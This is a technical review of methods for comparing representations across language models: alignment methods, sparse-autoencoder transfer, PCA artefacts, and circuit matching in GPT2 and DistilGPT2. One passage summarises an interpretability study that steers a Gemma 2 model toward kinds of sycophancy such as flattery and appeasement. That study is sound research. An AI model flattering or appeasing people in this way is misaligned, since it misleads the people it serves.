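### What other alignments hide

Every alignment method ignores some differences by design. Procrustes ignores rotations, reflections and permutations, but its score still drops if one model stretches some directions more than others. Suppose model C has the same activations as model A except that the values in dimension 2 are three times as large. The flattened cosine after the best rotation is 0.89, while each of the three other common methods would give a perfect score.

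The first method matches each unit in one model with the unit in the other whose values correlate most strongly with its own over the same tokens. Correlation subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so this method doesn't detect differences in offset and scale. It also fails if one model spreads over several units what the other keeps in one.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each model so that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This amounts to rescaling each model's activations until every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate, and then decomposing the cross-covariance as in Procrustes. The rescaling discards information about which directions matter, so a direction with a millionth of the main direction's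 variance counts just as much. CCA also overfits badly on small samples. If there are no more tokens than dimensions, every correlation is normally 1, even for noise.

Unrestricted linear regression predicts model B's activations from model A's using a matrix with no constraints on its form. Unlike the other methods, it can give a different result when the two models are swapped. If model D kept only the first dimension of model A and set the second to zero, a regression from A would predict D perfectly, but a regression from D would explain only 90% of the variance in A. Reporting only the first result would hide that D lacks A's second dimension.

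| Method | What it fits | Differences it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Matching units by correlation | A pairing of single units | Order, offset and scale of units |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | A rotation or reflection | Rotation, reflection and order |
| CCA | A linear map for each model | Any invertible linear change, including how much variance each direction has |
| Regression from A to B | Any matrix | Any invertible linear change, and whatever A contains that B lacks |

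It seems sensible to choose the method that ignores only the changes the network itself can compensate for. For MLP neurons, that means matching single units, because a rotation would change the output. Procrustes suits the residual stream, where the rescaling step prevents the network from compensating for most kinds of stretching. Procrustes is too strict for the 64 numbers inside an attention head, because the next matrix can undo any invertible linear change to them. An easy solution is to compare heads by the full-width vectors they write to the stream.

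Model stitching feeds one model's mapped activations into the other to test whether the second model can use them, which none of these scores shows.

### Dictionaries that match but fail to transfer

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) uses Procrustes to examine a common argument, based on sparse autoencoders, that two models have learned the same features. A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a list of feature values, and its decoder stores one direction per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its feature's value and adding the results. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. They often train a dictionary on each model and report the cosines between matching directions as evidence that the features are the same.

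McCann tested whether a dictionary with high cosines also works on the other model. The experiment used Pythia-70m, a small public language model available in nine versions trained from different random seeds, and a toy transformer with 104,448 weights that tracks nested brackets. The main set of toy models was five seeds with the same input and output weights. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on each seed's residual stream at several depths, then ran one seed's autoencoder on the activations of the others, first directly and then after a Procrustes rotation.

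The measure of success was explained variance, which is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always predicting the mean activation.

| Comparison between seeds | Toy model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a matching direction (cosine above 0.5) | At least 98% in later layers | At least 99% in middle layers |
| Average best cosine | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
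| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal position | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature values without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature values after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Without the rotation, the autoencoder mostly did worse than predicting the mean, even though the dictionaries matched almost perfectly. With the rotation, it reconstructed activations almost as well as it did on its own model. Five more toy seeds with nothing in common gave similar results, with explained variance between 0.965 and 0.987 after rotation.

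The fitted rotations were also large. The distance between R and the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries) is √(2d − 2 tr(R)). A random rotation has a trace near 0, so at Pythia's width of 512 its distance should be about √1024, or 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99 for the fitted rotations and could not distinguish them from random ones by their eigenvalues either.

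This is good evidence that separately trained models don't share coordinates, but it doesn't show that they have the same representation in different coordinates, because a rotation fitted to two unrelated sets of activations would usually look random too. In a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann singles out the claim of randomness as needing scrutiny.

The high cosines between dictionaries are harder to explain. At width 512, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.044, so the best match among the roughly 4,000 directions in a Pythia dictionary should typically stay below 0.2 if the models' coordinates are randomly rotated. McCann found averages above 0.9 before any alignment and does not explain how both results can hold. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random values, with many of their directions hardly moving during training. This possibility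 needs to be ruled out, because the cosines would then provide little information about the language models.

The reconstruction scores are also less impressive than they look, because random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the toy model. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild almost anything with roughly the right covariance. McCann reports no test of the rotation on held-out text, but overfitting is probably not the main problem, since the Pythia data contained about 65,000 tokens.

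Correlating feature values is a stricter test, because the result depends on features being active on the same tokens. The rotation raised these correlations considerably, but they remained far below the 0.96 to 1.00 that McCann measured within a single toy model. In Pythia, between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. McCann describes the remaining mismatch as small, but these results don't support that description. A rotation appears to account for a substantial part of the difference between seeds, but not all of it.

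McCann also compared two checkpoints from one training run. An autoencoder trained on layer 3 of a Pythia model scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 on the other checkpoint, and 0.73 on the other after a rotation. That rotation was a distance of 16.81 from the identity, which means an average cosine of 0.72 between each coordinate axis and its rotated position. This is only one pair of checkpoints, and the earlier one came about 2% of the way through training, when a model is still changing fast. Even so, a student that starts with its teacher's layers and then trains for a long time may not keep the teacher's coordinates.

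### Comparisons that need no common coordinates

Some quantities already have the same meaning in every model. An attention pattern is a table of how much weight each token gives to each earlier token, so its rows and columns refer to tokens in the text, not to the model's dimensions. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses attention patterns to test whether retraining a model from a new random seed produces the same heads.

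They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds for each of the smaller variants and five for each of the 12-layer ones. They compared each attention head with every head in the same layer of another seed by flattening both heads' attention patterns on each prompt, taking the cosine similarity, and averaging over prompts. The highest average was the head's score for that pair of seeds, and its stability was the mean of its scores over all the other seeds.

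Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, which gives some support to pairing layers by position. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that shrinks weights separately from the main update, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed prediction quality. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like representational similarity analysis (RSA), CKA compares how inputs relate to one another within each model, so rotations do not affect it.

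A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so these cosines can't fall below 0. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same for every head. If one head spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and another always attends to the first token, the cosine between their patterns is 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but some of the fall probably comes from the measure itself.

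Attention patterns also show only where a head reads from. Two heads with identical patterns may copy different information, so matching patterns alone are weaker evidence of a shared function than matching patterns and outputs.

MLP neurons can differ in order between models but can't be rotated, so one can compare their activity directly after accounting for the order. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of language models from different families on about 10 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was the other's closest match, and called the neurons in these pairs "Rosetta Neurons".

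Across models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights, the number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would thus have three to five times as many matched ones, so the matched share would fall by half or more. The method finds at least one match in any pair of models, because the two neurons with the highest correlation always count as a match, however weak that correlation is. Dravid and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on untrained networks, where they found few matches and no consistent growth with size.

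At least some matched neurons respond to something specific. Dravid and colleagues used one from a Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages, and it achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Larger models may have as much in common as smaller ones, even though a smaller fraction of their neurons match. Dravid and colleagues propose that a neuron devoted to one important feature tends to recur in other models, while less important features share neurons in combinations that differ from model to model. If so, two models could represent the same features without having matching neurons for most of them.

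## PCA plots of mean token activations

Cosine similarity compares only two vectors at a time, so researchers often use PCA to plot how a whole set of activations is arranged. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first principal component as the unit vector along which the data vary most. Each later component is at right angles to all earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

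### The procedure

Suppose two models have the same width d, and a researcher wants to compare one component in each on n prompts of T tokens. The joint version of the procedure has these steps:

1. Run both models on all n prompts and record the component's activation at every position.
2. For each model and each position, average the activations over the prompts. This gives T mean vectors per model.
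3. Stack the mean vectors of both models as the rows of a matrix X, with 2T rows and d columns.
4. Subtract the average row from every row.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal directions, ordered by their singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest.
6. Multiply X by the first two columns of V. Each mean vector now has two coordinates, which go on the plot.
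7. Report the share of variance that each component explains, which for component k is σₖ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Step 2 makes sense only if a position plays the same role in every prompt. Prompts built from one template usually meet this condition. In ordinary text, position 5 may hold a noun in one prompt and a comma in the next, so the average mixes their activations.

The percentages in step 7 need a baseline, because two components always explain much of the variance when there are only a few points. Three points always lie in a plane, so two components explain 100% of their variance. If m vectors have equal length and are all at right angles, each of the m − 1 components explains the same share, so the top two explain 2/(m − 1), which is 40% for six vectors and about 5% for forty.

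A long first-token vector distorts the plot much as it distorts a flattened cosine. If a model has 20 mean vectors, all at right angles, and the first has length 100 while the others have length 1, the first component explains 99.8% of the variance and the other 19 positions nearly overlap on the plot. A second plot without the first position would show how those 19 are arranged.

### What averaging removes

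The variance of individual activations is the sum of the variance between the position means and the variance between prompts around each mean. Averaging over n prompts divides the second part by n, so a plot of the means shows almost none of it, even when it is large.

Suppose that, along some direction, the means at two positions differ by 1, while the activations at each position vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 prompts, each mean has a standard error of 0.1, so the two means look clearly separate. But someone guessing the position from a single activation along that direction would be right only 52% of the time.

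*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another, with the people's names replaced by made-up aliases. It then averaged the model's activations on new questions about the aliases in each set, which gave six mean vectors. In a PCA of these vectors, the first component explained 72% of the variance and the second 10.4%, and the means lay along a slight curve. But the plane of these two components contained only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations, and the six clouds of activations overlapped heavily.

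The activations nevertheless encoded training order. A linear probe distinguished aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases not used to train the probe. PCA on the individual activations did not show this separation. In a version of the experiment with two training stages, the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance, and the two groups overlapped completely on the first two components.

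The groups therefore looked more distinct than they were in the PCA of the means, and identical in the PCA of the individual activations. The plot of means is also a poor guide to how strong the signal is. After Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, probe accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing gives 50%, but the six means were still in their original order. It would help if authors plotted the individual activations behind the means, or at least stated how much of the activations' variance the plotted plane contains.

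### Joint, separate and projected fits

The procedure above fits one PCA to both models. A researcher can also fit a separate PCA to each model, or fit a PCA to one model and project the other's means onto its principal components. These methods can produce very different plots of the same data.

Suppose model A's means at three positions are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and model B's are the same points shifted by (0, 10). The average of all six points is (1, 5). Subtracting it from each point leaves squared first coordinates that add up to 4 and squared second coordinates that add up to 150. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the first principal direction is (0, 1), the direction of the shift, and it explains 150/154, or 97%, of the variance. The plot shows two tight groups far apart, one per model, and the differences between positions account for the remaining 3%.

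If the researcher subtracts each model's own mean before running PCA, both sets become (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so they coincide in the plot. The first component is now (1, 0) and explains all of the variance. Both plots are correct: a constant difference between the models dominates the first, and the second shows that this is the only difference between them.

Fitting PCA separately also gives each model the coordinates −1, 0 and 1, though one set may be reversed. The models don't need equal widths or shared coordinates, because each model's plotted coordinates depend only on the dot products between its own centred means, which don't change when its activations are rotated. The other versions require shared coordinates or a prior alignment. Without either, a joint plot could separate two models that differ only by a rotation.

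Fitting PCA on A and projecting B hides any difference at right angles to A's main directions. In the example, A's principal direction is (1, 0), so B's projected means match A's even if nobody centres B, and the shift of 10 disappears. They would still match if B's middle mean were (1, 15) instead of (1, 10), although B would then vary a lot in a direction where A doesn't. The researcher could detect this by computing the share of B's variance that A's direction captures, which would be only 11%.

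| Version | Result for the shifted models | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint fit, one shared mean | Two groups, with 97% of the variance between them | How do the models differ, constant offsets included? |
| Joint fit, each model centred first | The sets coincide | Do the positions have the same arrangement in shared coordinates, offsets aside? |
| Separate fits | The sets match, possibly after a reversal | Is the arrangement within each model the same, whatever its coordinates? |
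| Fit on A, project B | The sets coincide | How does B vary along the directions that matter most in A? |

A joint fit also gives more weight to the model with longer vectors. If B's activations were ten times as long as A's, B would contribute about a hundred times as much variance, and the components would mostly describe B. Dividing each model's centred means by their overall size prevents this, but hides any real difference in scale.

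### Signs, swaps and principal angles

If the data vary most along a direction v, they vary just as much along −v, and which of the two the software returns is arbitrary. A plot of two components has four equally valid versions that differ only in which axes are reversed, so two identical models can give mirror-image plots when PCA is fitted to each separately.

The order of the components can be almost as arbitrary. When two components explain exactly the same share of variance, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane fits equally well. When the shares are nearly equal, a small change in the data can swap the components or mix them.

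Climate scientists often see principal components swap order, because they apply PCA to many simulations of the same planet. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, 2026) describes two patterns of winter air pressure over the North Atlantic that explain 14.9% and 11.5% of the variance in observation-based data. Their order differed between two runs of the same climate model. For two Southern Hemisphere patterns whose shares of variance differ by only about one percentage point, the fraction of runs with the order reversed ranged from 0% to 93% across 17 climate models.

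The same problem arises when comparing the principal directions of two neural networks. For MLP layers, Haskins and Adams take the top three principal directions of each model's centred token-by-feature matrix. They compute the cosine between the two models' first directions, between their second directions, and between their third directions, then average the absolute values. Taking absolute values removes the effect of arbitrary signs, but the score still depends on the order of the directions. If both models have the same three directions but the first two are swapped in one model, the first two cosines are 0 and the score falls from 1 to 0.33, even though the directions span the same space.

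Comparing the spaces instead of the individual directions avoids this. Let V_A and V_B be matrices whose columns are the top k principal directions of the two models. The singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the two spaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle, up to the k-th, is the smallest angle between two directions that are perpendicular to those already chosen in their own spaces.

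| Model B's top three directions | Mean absolute cosine | Principal angles |
|---|---|---|
| The same as A's | 1 | 0°, 0°, 0° |
| A's first two, swapped, and A's third | 0.33 | 0°, 0°, 0° |
| A's first two, rotated by 45° in their plane, and A's third | 0.80 | 0°, 0°, 0° |
| A's first, second and fourth | 0.67 | 0°, 0°, 90° |

Principal angles don't fix the problem in the last row. If A's third and fourth components explain nearly the same share of variance, they can swap order by chance, which moves one direction out of the top three and produces an angle of 90°. It is best to choose k where the explained variance drops sharply, or to report several values of k. Principal angles also give every direction equal weight, even one that explains 1% of the variance, so they are best reported alongside the variance shares.

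The squared cosines of the principal angles between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space average k/d, which is 0.004 for k = 3 and d = 768. This baseline is too lenient for the same reason that the 1/√d rule is too lenient for single vectors. Like a joint fit, principal angles require shared coordinates or a prior alignment.

Shields and colleagues discuss two other fixes. One is to match each component to the reference component it most resembles, though different measures of similarity sometimes give different matches. The other is to project every dataset onto the components of one reference dataset. This amounts to fitting PCA on A and projecting B, and it can hide structure that the reference lacks.

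### Arches and waves from smooth data

PCA plots of ordered data, such as successive positions in a prompt, often show an elegant curve that may be unrelated to the task.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. When the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps n, the steps are almost at right angles to one another. The dot products between the points then depend only on their places in the sequence, and so do the plotted coordinates. On component k, the coordinate at step t is proportional to

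cos(πkt/n)

and for long walks, component k explains a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component is thus half a cosine wave and explains about 61%. The second is a full wave and explains about 15%.

With θ = πt/n, the first coordinate is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1. The second coordinate is therefore a quadratic function of the first, so the plot is a parabola, often called an arch or horseshoe. Other pairs of components give more complicated loops known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the curves matched the formula closely.

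These shapes have confused researchers before. According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a 2016 paper used PCA to plot a network's weights throughout training and reported oscillations that its author found hard to explain.

PCA can also produce waves from data other than random walks. In his 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Maxwell Shinn showed that data that change smoothly over time or space give wave-shaped components even if nothing in the data oscillates, and so do copies of one signal shifted in time. In their commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording add that very different datasets can have the same principal components. They illustrate this with a plain cloud of points, a set of separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur, all with identical components.

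Token activations averaged at each position are likely to vary smoothly from one position to the next. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits activations into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the text. In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the positional part forms a continuous, low-dimensional curve on both web text and code. Averaging over prompts keeps this part, along with the effect of any words that the template repeats in every prompt. A useful control is to make the same plot from unrelated text of the same length, because if the curve still appears, the task didn't produce it.

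This is a serious problem for comparing models. Two unrelated random walks of the same length, fitted separately, give nearly the same plot up to reversed axes, because the formula contains nothing specific to either walk. The correlation between their first coordinates would be close to 1 or −1. So if the plots for two models both show an arch over 20 positions, with about 76% of the variance in the first two components, we can't conclude that the models process the prompt in the same way. A joint fit would separate the two walks, since their steps point in different directions, but it requires shared coordinates.

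For a random walk of six points, the first two principal components should explain about 64% and 17% of the variance, or 81% together. For the six training-order means, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured 72% and 10.4%, or 82% together, and the plot also had a slight curve. The plot alone is therefore weak evidence for a dedicated "recency" direction. Better evidence is that the lines through the means were roughly parallel across four separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases, which would not happen with independent random walks. All four runs began from the same pretrained model, which probably explains why their directions were comparable.

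### When the largest component is not the one of interest

PCA ranks directions by variance, so the top components may not show the difference a researcher cares about if other differences are much larger. A common remedy is to apply PCA to differences between means, but this can also fail.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, studied six contrasts in how a prompt frames a question, such as describing it as safety-critical or as mere practice. For each contrast, they subtracted the model's mean activation under one framing from its mean under the other, then ran PCA on the six difference vectors. In five models from the Qwen3 and Llama 4 families, the first component explained between 68% and 97% of the variance. Linear probes trained on each contrast gave six directions nearly at right angles to each other, with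 an average absolute cosine below 0.06 and a maximum of 0.25, but on a PCA plot the six contrasts would seem to vary along a single line.

Li, Bai and colleagues attribute the large first component to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified. This explanation is doubtful because both sides of every contrast contain added framing text, so subtracting one side from the other should cancel most of such a signal. If the analysis centred the difference vectors, as PCA normally does, it also removed any part of the signal that was equally strong in all six. The component could instead reflect a signal whose strength varies between contrasts, or one difference vector that is much longer than the others. Comparing the lengths of the six vectors, and repeating the PCA after scaling them to equal length, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

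The small cosines between probes are not strong evidence of six separate signals, since unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular. In the smallest model, all the cosines were below 0.08, even though one of the six probes had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, and another reached only 0.55. The study clearly shows that activations can have a dominant first component and still contain contrasts that probes distinguish almost perfectly, as they did in the two larger Qwen3 models.

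It is often better to subtract a matched baseline from each activation before fitting PCA. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three kinds of sycophancy in a Gemma 2 model: agreeing to keep harmony, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. They ran 948 situations under a system prompt for each kind and under a neutral one. The cosine similarity between activations for the same situation under different system prompts was about 0.99, nearly the same as between different situations under one system prompt. PCA on the raw activations would therefore mostly have described what the kinds had in common.

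For each situation, Jain and colleagues subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt, which removes the situation's contribution far more precisely than subtracting one overall mean. The three kinds of sycophancy still shared a dominant direction and differed in components with less variance. Adding to neutral runs a kind's average shift along its top eight principal directions reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for flattery, 86% for harmony and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the principal directions from sycophantic runs had little effect, so the model evidently had other ways to produce the behaviour. A direction that stands out in a PCA plot may therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

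### Averages over personas

PCA of means is more reliable when there are many means and they have no natural order. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent characters they can play.

They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as a pirate, a ghost or a consultant, and generated 1,200 responses per role to a fixed set of questions. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the responses that played it fully, and separately over those that played it partly. They dropped averages based on fewer than ten responses, which left between 377 and 463 mean vectors per model. The first 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model, explained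 70% of the variance in these vectors. For several hundred unrelated vectors of equal length, 19 components would explain only about 5%.

The three models don't share coordinates, so Lu and colleagues fitted PCA to each one separately and compared the roles' positions. In each model, they computed the cosine similarity between each component and every role vector, then correlated the resulting lists of numbers between models.

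| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | Close to 0 |

In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The model's ordinary assistant persona lies near the reviewer and consultant end. The agreement on this component is convincing, since roles have no built-in order that could produce an arch. The falling agreement on later components is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues compared components of the same rank, so some of the disagreement could come from components that swapped ranks or mixed between models. Comparing the top three components as a set would show how much.

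The shared first component also doesn't prove that the models represent personas in the same way. A ghost and a consultant use different words, and any model that processes those words will probably have different average activations for the two personas. The same concern applies to a comparison of Gemma's base version, which had no training as an assistant, with its finished version. Their principal components were nearly identical, but both versions processed the same responses, all generated by the finished one.

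Lu and colleagues warn that the first component may not separate the assistant from other characters in every model. For other models, they recommend using the Assistant Axis, which is the mean activation of the ordinary assistant minus the mean over all fully played roles, because it doesn't depend on the order of components. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each of the three models.

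A follow-up study, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), computed the axis in Qwen3-32B for English and 30 other languages and measured how much it varies by chance. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Repeating the whole procedure gave two English axes with a cosine of 0.969 and two Swahili axes with a cosine of 0.886, so the averages were noisier in Swahili. If the noise in separate runs is independent, dividing 0.378 by the square root of 0.969 × 0.886 corrects for it. This raises the cosine only to 0.41, so most of the difference between the English and Swahili axes is not sampling noise.

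## The measures applied to distilled and compressed transformers

Haskins and Adams studied how GPT2 and its student DistilGPT2 continue a sequence of numbers. They identified the components each model needs, matched them between the models using attention patterns, cosine similarity and PCA, and ablated them to measure how much each model relies on them. They repeated parts of the study on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a student with half of Llama's layers.

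Each prompt contains four consecutive numbers among filler words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2" and so on) and ends just before the fifth number. The logit difference compares the fifth number, which is correct, with the fourth.

### The circuit search

A circuit is the set of components, and connections between them, that a model needs for a task. To find it, Haskins and Adams ablated attention heads and MLP layers one by one, working backwards through the layers and then forwards. They replaced each component's activations with an average over corrupted prompts, in which the numbers don't form a sequence, and kept the components whose ablation reduced the logit difference by at least 20%.

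Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 19.0% in GPT2 and 19.9% in DistilGPT2. Ablating only the circuit lowered it from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT2. The circuits are therefore necessary and account for most of each model's performance, but about a fifth of it depends on components that the comparison leaves out.

### Matching attention heads

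The table shows the main heads and how much ablating each one changed the logit difference. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| What the head does | GPT2 | Change | DistilGPT2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to earlier mentions of similar tokens | Layer 1, head 5 | −27.8% | None found | |
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | −33.2% | Layer 2, head 4 | −87.7% |
| Moves the numbers to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | −41.6% | Layer 3, head 11 | −72.8% |
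| Computes the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | −34.9% | Layer 4, head 1 | −77.6% |

Each ablation costs the student at least about twice as much performance as the teacher. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student is more fragile because it has fewer backup components. They also found a probable backup for GPT2's number detector (head 10 in the same layer), so the 33% may understate how much GPT2 uses that function.

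Ablating a head or MLP layer caused an average loss of 3.1% in GPT2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2. DistilGPT2 has half as many components, so the same total loss would double the average. The remaining factor of two could reflect greater fragility.

In all three matched pairs, the head has the same number in both models, which would happen by chance only once in 1,728 cases. The layers also fit the list that Li and colleagues give for DistilBERT, which started with BERT's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT2 started with the same layers of GPT2, then GPT2's layers 4, 7 and 9 would become its layers 2, 3 and 4, as in the table. Only one of the four pairs that Haskins and Adams report for a second task fits the list, but several of those matches are loose. It is very likely that DistilGPT2 started with these layers and that its matched heads developed from the corresponding GPT2 heads.

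This also suggests that the head is missing because layer 1 is not on the list, so the student would never have received it. The same reason would explain why DistilBERT lacks a similar head found in BERT's layer 1. This explanation is simpler than Haskins and Adams's suggestion that students discard the function because it isn't crucial.

Two heads with similar attention patterns can still produce different outputs. The researchers converted the output of each head that computes the next number into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The correct number was among the top five tokens on 87% of prompts in GPT2, the teacher, and 97% in DistilGPT2, the student. The last number in the prompt, which is a wrong answer, was among the top five on 59% of prompts in GPT2 but only 4% in DistilGPT2.

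### The same pair of models on dates and names

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) found the same match between GPT2's layer 9, head 1 and DistilGPT2's layer 4, head 1 on a different task. The models had to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18" with a later year. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. DistilGPT2 gave later years a total probability of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for GPT2.

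They describe this as "active remapping" of a late-layer mechanism into a shallower model. That seems doubtful, since they also state that DistilGPT2 began with every other layer of GPT2, and the head is where it would be if training had left it in place. However, head 5 in layer 1 had a similar effect on the date task in both models, which does not fit the copying explanation because DistilGPT2's layer 1 should come from GPT2's layer 2.

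Their other task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the right name. GPT2 chose correctly 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT2 only 35.2%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. In GPT2, attention heads called name movers attend from the last token to the correct name and copy it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched DistilGPT2 for heads with similar attention patterns. The closest match for one name mover had a correlation of 0.65 with it but attended slightly more to the wrong name. The correlation can be high despite this error because it covers the whole attention pattern, while the task depends mainly on two of the pattern's many entries.

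The heads in GPT2's layers 6 to 11 have been treated as having no counterpart in a six-layer student, but those in layers 7, 9 and 11 probably do have one. Haskins and Adams loosely matched a GPT2 name mover with DistilGPT2's layer 5, head 2. If DistilGPT2's layer 5 derives from GPT2's layer 11, that head descends from GPT2's layer 11, head 2, also a name mover. The DistilGPT2 head has roughly the right attention pattern but attends much less to the correct name, so distillation seems to have weakened the head rather than removed it.

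### Pairing the MLP layers of GPT2 and DistilGPT2

MLP layers have no attention patterns to inspect, so the similarity scores matter more for them. Haskins and Adams describe their score as the mean absolute cosine between the top three principal directions of two layers.

| GPT2 MLP | DistilGPT2 MLP | Similarity | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9 | Layer 4 | 0.634 | The student merges two teacher layers |
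| Layer 10 | Layer 4 | 0.687 | The student merges two teacher layers |
| Layer 8 | Layer 3 | 0.240 | No counterpart |
| Layer 8 | Layer 4 | 0.360 | No counterpart |
| Layer 11 | Layer 5 | −0.302 on the first token, 0.721 on average for the others | The layers diverge on the first token |

The −0.302 can't be an average of absolute cosines, because such an average is never negative. It is presumably the cosine between the two models' mean activations at that position. So the paper reports at least two kinds of cosine, and a 0.72 of one kind can't be compared with a 0.69 of the other.

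If the scores for layers 8 to 10 are averages over three directions, they are also less precise than they look. One shared direction is enough for a score of 0.33, and two are enough for 0.67. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions score about 0.03 on average. Layer 8 could therefore share one direction with the student's layer 4, perhaps one that a long first-token vector creates in both models.

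The evidence for merging is mixed. The correct number emerges as the top prediction around layers 9 and 10 in GPT2 and at layer 4 in DistilGPT2, as expected if layer 4 did the work of both teacher layers. The student's layer 4 also resembles layer 10 slightly more than layer 9, which would be notable if it began as a copy of layer 9. But neighbouring layers often resemble each other, so similarity to both is weak evidence of a merger. On the date task, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 contributed most in GPT2, and those in layers 4 and 5 in DistilGPT2, so the work of layer 10 may have moved to layer 5, the student's last layer, instead. A better test would be whether the student's layer 4 resembles the sum of the two teacher layers' outputs more than it resembles either alone.

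Ablating GPT2's layer 8 MLP raised the logit difference by 0.146, so this layer slightly hurts performance. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation filtered out this behaviour. But layer 8, like layer 1, is not on the list of copied layers, so the student may never have had it.

The most striking feature of their PCA plots is the first-token difference in the last layer, which they suggest could affect tasks where the first token matters a lot. The two models' first tokens lie in opposite corners, while the other tokens cluster together. However, this difference can't affect which number the model predicts at the end of the prompt, because no attention head comes after the last MLP to carry its output from the first position to a later one. The MLP's output at the first position affects only the prediction of the second token.

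### Two pairs of layers in BERT and DistilBERT

In the comparison of BERT and DistilBERT, each model depends on its MLP in one pair with high cosine similarity, but only BERT depends on its MLP in another pair with even higher similarity. The last two rows convert the percentages to logits, using baseline logit differences of 1.17 for BERT and 0.49 for DistilBERT.

| | BERT layer 6, DistilBERT layer 2 | BERT layer 11, DistilBERT layer 5 |
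|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.842 | 0.928 |
| Change when ablated, BERT | −84.35% | −76.68% |
| Change when ablated, DistilBERT | −100.00% | −4.98% |
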